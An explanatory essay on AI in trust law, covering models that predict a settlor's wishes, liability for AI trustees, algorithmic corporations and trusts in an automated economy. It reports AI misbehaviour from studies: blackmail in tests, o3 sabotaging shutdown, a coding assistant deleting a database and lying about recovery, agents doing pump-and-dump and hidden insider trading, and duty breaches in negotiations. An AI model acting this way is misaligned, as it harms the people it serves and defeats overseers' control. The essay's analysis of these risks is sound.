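Training on text in which the model only advised people on their own dilemmas matched the best result from such examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent.

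These results suggest that a model trained on Ruth's reasons would follow her wishes in a new situation better than one trained only on a list of her decisions. But Kutasov and colleagues were teaching widely shared values, and they could recognize blackmail. It would be much harder to tell whether a model had kept Ruth's particular attitude to vanity.

As a safeguard, Ruth could answer several hundred hypothetical questions, and the bank could keep some of her answers secret and adopt a new model only if it predicted them well. The secrecy matters because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like those in a test improved the test score without improving behavior in separate audits. This safeguard still could not show what Ruth would have thought of something invented after her death.

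Reading the model's explanations is also becoming a weaker check. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The model might give the bank a persuasive account of Ruth's wishes that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

### Can a model predict one person's choices?

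Several research teams have given models detailed records of real people and compared the models' predictions with those people's own answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the interviews and some survey answers, then asked it to predict other answers. Participants repeated the survey two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

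In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built models from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy and luxury goods.

| What the model predicted | With the person's records | Without personal information | The same person, asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in a national survey (answers matched) | 72.8% | 59.3% | 79.5% |
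| Choices in games for real money (average error, lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Answers in 19 new studies (accuracy) | 74.8% | 73.4% | Not measured |

On the survey, the records raised the model's accuracy about two-thirds of the way from that of guessing the most common answer to that of people matching their own answers. But the records did not help in the money games, where participants made choices such as how much to share with someone else. Those choices are closer to a trustee's work than opinions about politics or religion are.

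The third result is weaker than it looks, because random answers scored 62.9 percent on the same measure. The average correlation between the models' answers and people's own was only 0.20.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a model can score well without knowing much about the individual. They split each answer into four parts:

*answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular view on that question + noise*

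A general tendency might be a habit of rating everything highly, while a particular view might be an unusual dislike of cosmetic surgery. Ahn and colleagues measured how much each part contributed to differences from the average answer, using people who answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Particular views accounted for 54.8 percent of these differences, general tendencies for 6.4 percent and noise for 38.8 percent.

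The model recovered only about 10 percent of people's particular views, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent. Fine-tuning on people's answers made the models worse at recovering these views in both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could test it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes that a low average error on personality questionnaires does not show that a model has captured the individual.

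Park and colleagues' better survey results may partly reflect their newer model. Their interview records also overlapped with the test, directly answering about one question in ten and giving some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For a truly new event, such as the aging drug, the records might contain nothing to infer from.

More records would not necessarily make the system more accurate. When Park and colleagues removed 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, although Murphy expects accuracy to improve as the settlor provides more data. Ruth would probably gain more from explaining her views on health spending than from providing another thousand emails.

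All these studies tested predictions about living people, so they do not show how accurate a model would be forty years after someone's death. The person's own views might also have changed by then if they had lived.

### Can a model fill gaps in a legal document?

A model might do better if it started with the trust instrument and inferred any missing instruction. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested this with real contracts. They hid a term the parties had negotiated, described an event that would trigger it, and asked people and models to predict the term. Lay readers were right about half the time, lawyers 59 percent and models 88 percent. Models also did well on more than 100 further contracts.

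Arbel and Hoffman think the method could extend to wills and trusts, but they estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general information about how such deals usually work, and only a third from the wording of the particular contract. When the parties had chosen an unusual term, the models were correct in about 60 percent of cases. That was still better than any group of people, but a settlor's most personal instructions are likely to be unusual too.

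The hidden terms also dealt with events the parties had foreseen. Arbel and Hoffman argue that models could recover many terms the parties never wrote, but there is no original text to check those terms against.

Other research found that a model's reading of a legal text could depend on how the question was worded. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, with nine versions of each question. Changes as small as asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no" could alter the answer, and the models agreed at best moderately with human readers. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) found that three models gave unstable answers to between 10.6 and 50.4 percent of 500 legal questions.

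These were older models, so the error rates may no longer apply. But a descendant who wanted the drug could still keep rewording the question until the model approved it, which is a good reason for strict procedures. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties write "Choice of Model" clauses into their contracts. Ruth could similarly name the model, the records and the person who may ask questions in her trust instrument. She could also require that the model give the same answer to several neutral wordings of a question before the bank relied on it.

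### Unsigned wishes, independent judgment and tax

The law would not treat the model's answers as Ruth's own instructions, because she never signed them. A will generally needs a signature and witnesses, and it can usually adopt an outside document only if that document already exists when the person signs. Trusts made during life need less formality, but the person who creates an irrevocable trust normally cannot rewrite it alone, and a model trained to imitate that person has no more power to do so.

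Ruth could avoid this problem by giving a person or company the power to decide and telling them to consult the model. The decision would then rest on a power she had granted in a signed document. But an officer who automatically accepted every answer might breach the trustee's duty to use independent judgment. To make the model's answers binding, Ruth would need a trust director or a company trustee, and she would have to specify clearly in the terms whose decision counted.

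Murphy warns that a settlor who keeps too much control through the AI could bring the trust back into their taxable estate. Suppose a settlor puts $15 million into a trust, the most one person could give tax-free in 2026, and it grows to $50 million before the settlor dies. If the tax authorities decided that the settlor had kept control through the AI, the $35 million of growth could be taxable. At 40 percent, the bill would be $14 million.

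The risk is probably greatest if the settlor can retrain or direct the model while alive. A model that the settlor could not change and nobody consulted until after the settlor's death would look more like detailed written instructions. Creditors could also argue that the property still belonged to the settlor in substance, especially if the model could approve payments back to the settlor. These arguments appear to be untested in court.

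Murphy also notes a risk to privacy, since a settlor's private comments could become part of the record in a dispute. Daniel's children might then read what Ruth had thought of his spending. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that Murphy and Hirsch still think a settlor could name such a program as a decision-maker if humans also had an appropriate role, though they are less sure that anyone should.

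### Would it replace deviation and cy pres?

If Ruth gave someone the power to adapt the trust's terms on the model's advice, the family would have less need to ask a court for permission to deviate from them when circumstances changed. A trust protector can already hold such a power, so the model would add only information about what Ruth might have wanted.

A model trained on the owner's wishes could also make deviation harder to obtain, since that remedy is for circumstances the settlor did not anticipate. If Ruth had created a system for handling surprises, its defenders could argue that she had anticipated change and chosen how to deal with it. A confident answer from a model trained on her papers might seem like strong evidence of her probable intention, and anyone who disagreed might have to pay an expert to challenge it.

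The effect on cy pres could be more serious in states that still use the traditional test. The donor's heirs might use the model's answer to argue that the donor had no general charitable intent and that the property should therefore go to them.

Murphy thinks a model could have helped in the Buck Trust case, but it could only have drawn on evidence the judge already had, such as Mrs. Buck's five wills. His other example is the publisher Joseph Pulitzer, who told his family to preserve his newspaper, *The World*, for reasons beyond profit. The paper lost money after his death, and a model would have been useful only if Pulitzer had recorded how much loss he would accept.

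Courts would still be necessary. The Uniform Trust Code does not let a settlor remove a court's power to change a trust on these grounds. The trustee might need a court to use that power to replace the AI if its supplier closed or the model began to give absurd answers.

### The argument over "algorithmic dead hands"

The law professor Zachary Catanzaro makes the main case against such systems in *Algorithmic Dead Hands* (2024), published in the Fordham Intellectual Property, Media and Entertainment Law Journal. He warns that AI could give the dead lasting power over their heirs, make property impossible to transfer freely and concentrate wealth. States abolished their limits on long trusts without foreseeing that a person's intentions could persist in a machine, so he wants lawmakers to reconsider those changes to the rule against perpetuities and other limits on dead-hand control.

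The best reply starts with the damage that rigid instructions already do. Jotwell's review of Pennell and Weisbord's article on the dead hand paradox describes a settlor who forbids the trustee to sell shares in a company that later becomes obsolete. The living bear the loss, and the settlor's aim fails too. An AI that understood why the settlor wanted the shares could recommend selling them. An adaptive system also weakens Catanzaro's point about transfer, because it can let a trustee buy and sell freely.

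Rigid instructions eventually become obsolete, which frees the living from them. An AI that adapts to each new event could avoid becoming obsolete, so it could do less harm in each decision but control far more decisions over a much longer time.

A model with current knowledge partly answers Lam's objection that the dead are underinformed, but not his objection that they do not live with the results. If the bank spent Ruth's whole fund on the aging drug, only her descendants would suffer.

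Annino worries more about what happens inside the family. In her example, relatives ask an AI what their grandmother would have done, and everyone goes quiet when it answers. She thinks the important question is whether anyone then feels free to disagree. The prediction studies make this more troubling, because the family might be deferring to the average person's opinion, believing it was their grandmother's.

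Catanzaro is right about how long the control could last, but the evidence so far does not suggest that machines can preserve a dead person's wishes accurately. A sensible compromise would let trustees consult the AI without having to obey it, and would end its role after a fixed time. That time could be modeled on the old perpetuities rule, which limited the settlor's control roughly to the lifetimes of people the settlor could have known.

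### Can self-executing code do better?

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that transfers digital assets automatically when certain conditions are met. Ruth could use one to release money when a descendant turned 25. If nobody could change the code, a trustee could not delay the payment or favor another relative, and the descendant would not have to sue for it.

Using code to control payments works for simple conditions that a computer can verify. It fails when someone has to decide what "medical treatment" means or whether a hospital's report is true. If the code relies on an AI or an outside data source for that judgment, whoever controls the AI or the data source can influence the payment.

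Code also handles errors and property outside the blockchain poorly. If a program sent Ruth's money to the wrong person, a court could order that person to return it but might be unable to reverse the transfer directly. A program also cannot transfer a house unless the land registry recognizes the transaction. Giving someone the power to correct mistakes would solve some of these problems, but that person would need duties much like a trustee's.

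## Do the duties and penalties of trust law work on an AI manager?

The duties and penalties of trust law affect an AI manager only through the people and companies behind it. An AI system owns nothing that a court could take, and it has no career to lose. If a bank with ample money is liable for the system's decisions, the beneficiaries are about as well protected as they would be with a human manager. If they can sue only a company with little money, they may win in court and collect almost nothing.

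### What each remedy needs from the manager

A trustee who breaks a trust's terms must normally pay enough damages to restore the fund to the value it would have had without the breach. Damages compensate the beneficiaries and deter careless trustees, but only if the manager has wealth to lose. An AI system has none, so the trustee or the firm that operates the system has to pay.

That compensates the family just as well if the firm has the money. But it deters less reliably, because the system's behavior changes only if the firm chooses, tests and supervises it better. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares this to a law that could punish Walmart for an employee's violence but never the employee. Walmart can screen and supervise its staff, but the employee can prevent the violence far more easily.

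A disloyal trustee must also surrender any profit from the breach, even if the trust lost nothing. When an AI system manages the trust, any such profit goes to its operator or developer, perhaps as a commission or as extra sales of other products. A court can generally take that profit only from someone who owed the beneficiaries a duty or knowingly helped to break one. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers of AI assistants owe their users loyalty and care, which would limit self-dealing and require developers to disclose conflicts of interest. But this is a moral argument, and how far courts would impose such duties is unsettled.

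The ban on self-dealing suits AI better, because beneficiaries can generally cancel a forbidden sale without proving that the price was unfair or the motive bad. They do need to know who gained from the sale.

The difficulty is detecting a conflict of interest. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) describes an assistant that could favor an advertiser over its user without the user knowing. Such a bias could also arise without anyone planning it, as when a trading system rewarded by its operator for raising revenue learns to favor investments that pay a commission. Courts could respond by treating the operator's and developer's interests as the trustee's own. The Uniform Trust Code already presumes a conflict when a trustee makes a deal with its own agent.

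An AI system loses nothing when it is removed, whereas a bank loses fees and reputation. The threat of removal might even make matters worse. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. These models are now old, but a court would still do better to remove the operator as well as the software, because the operator could otherwise bring the same model back under another name.

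The duty to account requires a trustee to keep records and explain its decisions. Software can log every trade, but its explanations are less dependable. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that a model's written reasoning is often an unreliable guide to why it gave an answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

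An AI system's account of plain facts can also be wrong. In a 2025 incident that Arbel and colleagues mention, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told to change nothing, and falsely claimed that nobody could recover the data. Trustees should therefore rely on records from a separate custodian. Those records would show what an AI bought, but not whether it had a proper reason for refusing a descendant's request.

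Impartiality may be easier to check in an AI than in a human trust officer, because an auditor can run the same request through the software a thousand times with only the names changed. The main danger is that models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. A descendant who argues often and well might receive more than those who never write or are not yet born.

### Who pays for a $10 million loss?

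Suppose Ruth's perpetual trust for university fees has grown about 5 percent a year for eighty years, from $1 million to $50 million. An AI agent chooses the investments. The firm that operates the agent has a secret deal with a private lending fund, which pays the firm 5 percent of whatever its clients invest in the fund.

The agent puts $12 million of the trust's money into the fund, and the firm collects a $600,000 fee. The fund collapses, and the trust gets back only $2 million. Assuming the $12 million would otherwise have kept its value, the loss is $10 million. A descendant with the right to sue finds out about the fee.

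**The AI was a tool.** Ruth's bank licensed the agent and remained responsible for its trades. Trustees are not liable for every bad investment, and the bank took none of the secret fee. The family would therefore have to show that the bank had been careless. They would have a strong case, because the bank let software put 24 percent of the trust into one risky fund and never asked who was paying the supplier.

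The bank would then owe the full $10 million. It could sue the supplier, but their contract might limit the supplier's liability to, say, $250,000. A court might refuse to enforce that limit for a supplier that hid a commission, but the family would get its money either way.

**The AI worked for a delegate.** The bank delegated the investing to the firm that operates the AI. The firm owed the trust a duty of care and broke it. If the bank chose, instructed and reviewed the firm carefully, the bank owes nothing. If the firm can pay only $3 million, perhaps because its insurance excludes dishonesty, the trust bears the other $7 million.

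**The AI was the real decision-maker.** A small company serves as trustee, and its operating agreement requires it to follow the agent. The company owes $10 million but has only $100,000. The family could ask a court to make the owners pay, which courts sometimes do when owners have given a company too little money or used it to hide fraud. If the company had no owners, the family could not do this. The family could also sue the firm that took the fee, but might have to prove that the firm knowingly helped breach the trust.

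| The AI's role | Who owes the $10 million | What the family recovers | What the family loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool of a careless bank | The bank | $10 million | Nothing |
| Used by an investment firm that a careful bank hired | The firm | $3 million | $7 million |
| Decision-maker behind a small company trustee | The company | $100,000 | $9.9 million |

The figures leave out legal costs, and the last row assumes that the family recovers nothing from the owners or the operating firm.

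A company that only developed the underlying model would probably pay nothing in any of these cases. It has no contract with the family, and US courts generally do not let people recover purely financial losses from a careless manufacturer.

The family recovers less as the AI gains control only because the responsible party has less money. A company trustee with $10 million of its own, or with insurance that covered this kind of loss, would protect the family as well as the bank does. Regulators could therefore require any trustee that relies on AI to hold capital or insurance in proportion to what the AI could lose.

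### How AI agents behave with other people's money

One part of *AhaBench* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can run a simulated vending business for up to 365 days. The agent orders stock, reads messages from suppliers, sets prices and collects cash. A run ends early if losses reach $500 or if 20 days pass without a successful order.

The agent does not remember the whole year. For each decision it receives fixed instructions, the current state of the business and summaries of up to eight recent steps. Only those summaries and the state of the business connect the manager on day 300 to the manager on day 1. A penalty that depends on the manager remembering past misconduct would therefore have little effect.

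This test grew out of Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). The best models tested usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that failed, for example because of a forgotten order or a misread delivery schedule. Current models are far more capable.

According to *AutoVend* (2026), researchers have since built similar tests around a supermarket and a group of online stores, and they score such tests mainly by accumulated financial results. Profit is a poor measure of loyalty, because an agent could earn a high score by deceiving its suppliers. *AhaBench* also records the largest drop in profit from an earlier peak, which is closer to what a court would consider when judging prudence.

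In trading experiments, AI systems have committed misconduct that nobody requested. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by David Byrd in which AI agents trained to trade stocks learned to pump and dump, driving up a stock's price and then selling to the buyers attracted by the rise. Kolt and colleagues cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 traded on inside information and then hid its real reason from its manager.

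The most direct test of fiduciary duties comes from Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*. Liu had AI agents negotiate for clients over matters such as refunds, bills, deposits and sales. There were 252 situations, each with seven different tactics by the other side, which made 1,764 scenarios. A program then checked the record of each negotiation for five duties:

- loyalty to the client
- staying within the client's instructions
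- keeping the client's secrets
- honesty
- diligence.

Across all the models, 48 percent of the agreements broke at least one duty, with rates from 18 percent for the best model to 96 percent for the worst. The task was feasible, since simple programs that followed fixed rules succeeded without breaking the main duties 92 percent of the time. When such a program revealed its client's limit in a single sentence, the client's gain fell from 0.70 to zero on Liu's scale.

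These were simulated consumer bargains and did not test a secret commission like the one in Ruth's trust. But they show that closing a deal is poor evidence of loyalty. Models that reached more agreements also tended to rank higher on faithful success, yet nearly half of all agreements were faulty. A trustee choosing a model should consider how often it breaks its duties as well as the returns it earns. If a duty can be written as a fixed rule, such as never revealing a client's limit, ordinary software should enforce it.

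### A design and audit procedure

Some researchers want to build the duties into the AI system. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out an early procedure for doing this. It defines fiduciary AI as a system that upholds the duties its operator already owes, so the operator remains liable. A designer or auditor works through six steps, shown here for Ruth's trust.

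1. **Context.** Establish the system's purpose and the rules that apply. Here it manages a trust that may pay only for university fees.
2. **Identification.** Decide whose interests the system serves. These are Ruth's descendants, including those not yet born, and not the bank or the software supplier.
3. **Assessment.** Work out what those interests are. Behavior is an unreliable guide, because people often act against their own interests and many different goals can explain the same choice. For investments, the law offers a shortcut by telling trustees to seek good returns for a suitable level of risk.
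4. **Aggregation.** Combine the interests of different people and decide whose come first in a conflict.
5. **Loyalty.** Remove conflicts of interest from the design, then add specific duties such as disclosing any conflict that remains.
6. **Care.** Test for foreseeable errors, such as a system that finds an unintended way to score well or meets conditions unlike those in its training.

The third step can hide an important choice in a technical setting. Benthall and Shekman describe systems that value a decision roughly as follows:

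*value = benefit now + β × expected value from the next period onward*

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the future counts. If each period is a year, a dollar of benefit to a descendant in 50 years counts for about 8 cents today when β is 0.95 and about 60 cents when β is 0.99. An engineer could move money from unborn descendants to living ones by lowering β, without changing the text of the trust.

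Beneficiaries may also have reason to lie when asked what they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any rule for choosing one winner from people's rankings lets one person decide, allows only two possible outcomes, or can reward people for lying about their preferences. Benthall and Shekman therefore advise against letting a system keep learning people's interests from its live dealings with them.

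Some legal scholars doubt that anyone can engineer compliance with duties this broad, since judges apply them after the fact. Benthall and Shekman largely accept this, and call their checklist "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for compliance. But they reply that designers have to make ethical choices anyway, and that the law could one day specify steps that count as compliance.

In the $10 million example, an audit of the fifth step might have exposed the secret fee, but only if the auditor could read the operator's contracts. An audit before launch would miss a deal that the operator made a year later, so the bank would need to repeat the audit regularly. The results would help show whether the bank had been careful.

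The procedure also centers on the people a system serves, and Ruth is no longer one of them. If the designer measured only what her descendants wanted, the system might favor spending the money on houses. The designer has to include her restriction of the money to university fees at the first step, as a rule that the later steps cannot override.

### Training AI to follow the law

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) argued that AI developers, like people who write contracts, cannot list every future situation. Nay proposed using legal texts and methods to teach AI systems to apply broad standards to new facts, as people do.

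Kolt and colleagues call this field legal alignment and describe three ways to pursue it. Developers can train systems to obey the rules that would bind a person doing the same job, teach them how lawyers interpret unclear instructions, or copy legal structures such as the fiduciary's duty of loyalty.

One case study is an AI assistant that handles a user's financial transactions. The assistant should stay within the authority the user gave it, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when an instruction is unclear. Researchers would test how often it exceeded that authority in unfamiliar settings. Developers would block certain actions unless someone had approved them, and regulators could require the assistant to disclose conflicts of interest.

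The system would also have to identify which law applies to the trust. If Ruth's bank moved her trust to another state, some of the trustee's powers could change immediately. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving systems a regularly updated source of local law and testing whether they identify the right jurisdiction.

One objection is that developers will train systems to pass the tests. A system might then learn to break the law in ways that are hard to detect, or to obey its wording while defeating its purpose. Kolt and colleagues reply that other AI tests have the same weakness and that human lawyers exploit loopholes too. They recommend that experts look for failures the standard tests miss. They also want systems to learn legal reasoning, so as to follow a law's purpose as well as its wording.

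This reply is reasonable, but their paper proposes a research agenda and does not show that such training works. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on reasons changed its behavior more than training it on examples alone, which gives some grounds for hope.

Legal training might not have saved Ruth's $10 million, because an operator that wanted to hide the fee could keep it from the agent, and an agent can't disclose a fee it doesn't know about. Training would help more if the agent had come to favor the fund and could recognize the conflict. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a minimum standard and say it does not replace holding developers and users liable.

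### A company with an AI in charge

Arbel and colleagues want to make the AI itself respond to penalties. They first ask which AI to penalize. An assistant might start seventeen copies of itself, consult another company's model and give small tasks to cheaper models that shut down when they finish. If something goes wrong, it may be impossible to tell which of them was responsible or whom each was working for.

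Their solution is a new kind of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which is owned by identifiable people but run by AI systems. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public registry records its owners and a digital key that verifies its signature.

The AI system in charge can give other systems limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Any action with a valid signature counts as the company's own. The company cannot avoid liability by blaming one of its AI systems, because the law would not recognize them as separate from the company.

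Victims collect from the company's assets. The owners normally risk only what they have invested, but they could owe more if they directed the wrongdoing, committed fraud or gave the company too little money. Arbel and colleagues think that such companies should eventually be mandatory for AI agents that act in public, and that businesses should have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it.

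Whatever goal an AI system pursues, it needs money and computing power, so losing them in a lawsuit would make that goal harder to reach. The system in charge of the company would therefore avoid breaking the law and would share control only with systems whose goals matched its own. Companies that shared control carelessly would waste their money and fail.

If an A-corp had managed Ruth's investments, the signature on the $12 million purchase would have identified the company and its owners immediately. But if the company had only $2 million of its own, the family would still have lost $8 million. An A-corp acting as trustee might look richer than it was, because it would hold the trust's $50 million but could not use that money to pay its own debts.

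The penalty also deters a company more when it has more to lose. Suppose the A-corp itself would receive the $600,000 fee, has $2 million including that fee, and would lose everything if caught. Taking the fee pays on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 30 percent. If the company had $10 million instead, taking the fee would lose money on average once that chance rose above 6 percent. The bank should therefore insist on capital or insurance that matches the possible loss before it hires such a company.

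Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties can work on any system that pursues goals and adjusts its choices when their consequences change, even if it does not feel fear or pain as people do. They have built an online simulation in which language models respond to different legal penalties.

A more serious objection is that an AI system might behave well until it had enough money and power to ignore the law. Arbel and colleagues answer that a registered company would at least gather its resources where courts could see and seize them. They add that steady legal profits would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reason to help stop it. These checks would work only while the system depended on assets within a court's reach. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps alone cannot solve the problem.

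A trustee must not let its own goals influence how it manages the beneficiaries' property, but the proposal works best if an AI system wants resources for goals of its own. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might reward a successful system by letting it spend some of the company's money as it chose. Human trustees face a similar conflict, and the usual safeguards are an agreed fee and strict separation of the trust's money from their own. An A-corp would need both, along with a custodian outside its control to hold the trust's investments.

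## Would trusts still protect people if AI ran most of the economy?

If AI did nearly all the work in an economy, a trust would protect its beneficiaries only if its property kept its value and courts kept enforcing trusts. Families without wages would depend on both much more than families do now. Trusts could keep them comfortable, but legal title alone would give them little control over the economy and little defense against a government or an AI system that tried to take the assets.

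### Why automation could make trusts more important

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the main argument for this in December 2025. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think Thomas Piketty was wrong that inequality has always tended to grow unless wars or taxes interrupt it. They expect automation to make him right. Their reasoning has five steps:

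1. Today, capital needs workers. A third hammer adds little when people have two hands, so when the rich save more, returns on capital fall and wages rise. Capital has usually earned only 20 to 40 percent of income in developed countries.
2. Full automation removes this brake. If machines can do every job, an extra machine is useful even with nobody to operate it, and the share of income that goes to owners rises toward 100 percent.
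3. Ownership is much less equal than pay. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the public stock that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 percent.
4. Children can no longer work their way up, so their wealth depends on how much their parents have per child and how much of it the parents pass on.
5. Owners therefore invest in "commitment technology", or ways to stop themselves and their heirs from spending the money. Family trusts already do this, and AI agents may be easier to commit to a policy than people are. Charitable trusts that spend slowly also come to receive more of the world's income.

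If Daniel spent Ruth's $3 million today, her grandchildren could still earn a living. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy, a family that spent its fortune could almost never recover.

A few determined savers might be enough to produce this outcome. If two funds start equal and one grows by 6 percent a year after spending while the other grows by 4 percent, the first will be about 45 times as large after 200 years. In an interview that Patel published in June 2026, he and Trammell observed that such savers already exist, but their heirs waste the money or their foundations spend it. A trust whose AI manager never lost interest in saving would remove that limit. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, replied that rich people usually tire of accumulating wealth and start buying admiration, for example by building libraries. He had no answer to the point that a few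 exceptions might come to own most of the wealth.

Imas was more doubtful about the second step. People may keep paying for a human doctor or teacher because they value the human contact. In one of his experiments, buyers offered more for an art print when a person had made it, though much of that premium disappeared when there were 500 copies. Trammell answered that people invent new things to buy. He imagined a Mongolian economist of the distant past who might have predicted, wrongly, that people would one day have enough horses and yogurt and spend the rest of their money on singers. If Imas is right, Ruth's descendants could still earn wages and would need the trust less.

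### The premises behind the argument

Trammell and Patel ask what follows if Piketty's model holds in an automated economy. They do not assume that property rights will survive unchanged, and they recommend heavy taxes on capital and large inheritances. But their prediction about who ends up rich depends on several other conditions. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the ones he thinks they left unstated. The table applies his list to Ruth's trust.

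| Unstated premise | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives and thrives | The trust has no beneficiaries |
| People remain the main owners of capital | The trust may still pay well, but it owns a shrinking part of the economy |
| People can make sensible investment decisions although AI outthinks them | The bank cannot tell whether its AI manager is serving the family |
| Governments and AI systems respect private property forever, at any scale | Someone can take the fund |
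| A human government can still collect taxes | Families without trusts have no support |

Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion is simple mathematics once these premises are added. He does not believe the premises, and he finds it odd that Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts, but not AI systems, as future owners of capital.

### Keeping up with new forms of wealth

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that people could live off their investments in an AI economy and still control it. He compares them to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who began with most of the capital and political power. The new industries needed huge investments, so these families should have profited more than anyone, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players or irrelevant, often without a revolution.

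One reason was that wealth changed form. Factories and railways could grow much faster than farms, and the people who built them were mostly newcomers. An owner can try to keep up by buying a small part of every company, as an index fund does, but the fastest growth often happens in young firms that outsiders can't buy into. Patel suggests this helps explain why the Rockefellers' descendants don't own far more today.

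Trammell is less worried. Private firms hold about 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000, so an ordinary investor can still buy most of the market. In the June interview he added that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. Whether a trust benefits also depends on its terms. A bank that may sell any of the trust's assets can move the money into whatever is growing, but a trustee ordered to keep the family home must hold on to an ordinary house, which Trammell and Patel consider almost uniquely unsuited to benefiting from automation.

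Millidge thinks that even a well-diversified owner's share of wealth would shrink, because some of the gains always go to someone else. A medieval landlord could charge nearly all of a field's yield as rent because he knew what the field would produce, but he could not predict a factory's earnings, so the factory's owner kept much of the profit. Human investors would understand AI-run businesses even less, and AI systems that could own property would save and reinvest the profits those investors failed to collect.

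Small losses of this kind add up. If the original owners lose 1 percent of their share in each round of growth, they have 37 percent of the economy after 100 rounds. Millidge believes incumbents today probably keep less than half of new value. If they kept exactly half, they would have 12.5 percent after three rounds. Faster growth also makes each round shorter.

These figures are shares of the economy, which can fall while living standards rise. If the economy grew 100-fold and the human share fell from all of it to 10 percent, people would own ten times as much as before. Millidge expects that many people could live far better than they do now. Ruth's trust could pay every descendant's university fees even as the family's influence disappeared.

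The loss of influence could come first, because shareholders rarely control the managers of the companies they own. A bank that held shares in AI-run companies would be voting on businesses it could not understand. Millidge proposes preventing independent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially.

His disagreement with Trammell and Patel is about whether existing owners can buy into new kinds of wealth on good terms. Trust law can require a trustee to try to make such investments, but it cannot make them available.

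### When states no longer need their citizens

Even a well-invested trust needs courts. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states have served their citizens largely because they depended on them, and that AI could end this dependence in three areas:

- **Taxes.** Governments need productive workers to tax, so they have reasons to educate them and give them a voice. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, those reasons would weaken. Countries that live off oil revenue already tend to answer less to their citizens.
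- **Force.** Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government must avoid turning them or their families against it. Automated forces would not impose that limit.
- **Law.** People write, interpret and enforce the law. If AI took over much of this work, the law could become too complicated for anyone to use without AI.

This outcome could arise without anyone planning it. Each government would adopt AI to save money or keep up with its rivals, and voters might notice only that public services had improved. Elections could continue while officials relied on AI to work out what to enact and how to carry it out.

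Ruth's great-grandchildren would still have the right to sue the bank. But they would need a judge who took their claim seriously and officers willing to enforce the judgment against a powerful defendant. If an AI system decided the case for reasons they couldn't understand, they might not know whether an appeal was worth making.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that replacing lost wages with government payments would not remove the danger, because the government would gain economic power over people just as it stopped needing their work and taxes.

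In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think this view may be too fatalistic. Developed countries already make large payments to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose work the economy hardly uses. Rich taxpayers support a legal system that makes each of them pay, and this arrangement could continue indefinitely. However, old people vote, and most workers expect to be old one day, so today's pensions are weak evidence of how a government would treat people who had no economic role at any age.

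Trammell and Ho accept that people might want a stronger guarantee. They compare several ways to provide one, from cash payments to giving every citizen shares. Their most extreme option gives people physical devices that can switch off machines they own, which would work like a strike.

Trammell and Patel also think democracies could still regulate and redistribute. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They suggest that ordinary people might keep some political power because they could still cause serious damage. Kulveit replied in a comment on their essay that the weapons they had in mind threaten people more than they threaten machine-run states, and that a government might treat a dangerous population as a problem to control.

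Capital could also move to countries with lower taxes. If a low-tax and a high-tax country start with equal capital and investors send all their new money to the low-tax one, it will hold twice as much capital as the other after about a decade at 5 percent interest, or after a year at 100 percent. If returns were very high, countries might compete for capital the way American states did when they gave up their limits on trusts.

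This dispute depends on whether voters can keep control of the state after losing their economic importance. If they can, people would be safer, but a government strong enough to control AI companies could also tax dynastic trusts heavily, as Trammell and Patel recommend. That would help families who never had a trust but frustrate settlors who wanted their fortunes to grow forever.

### Giving AI a stake in property law

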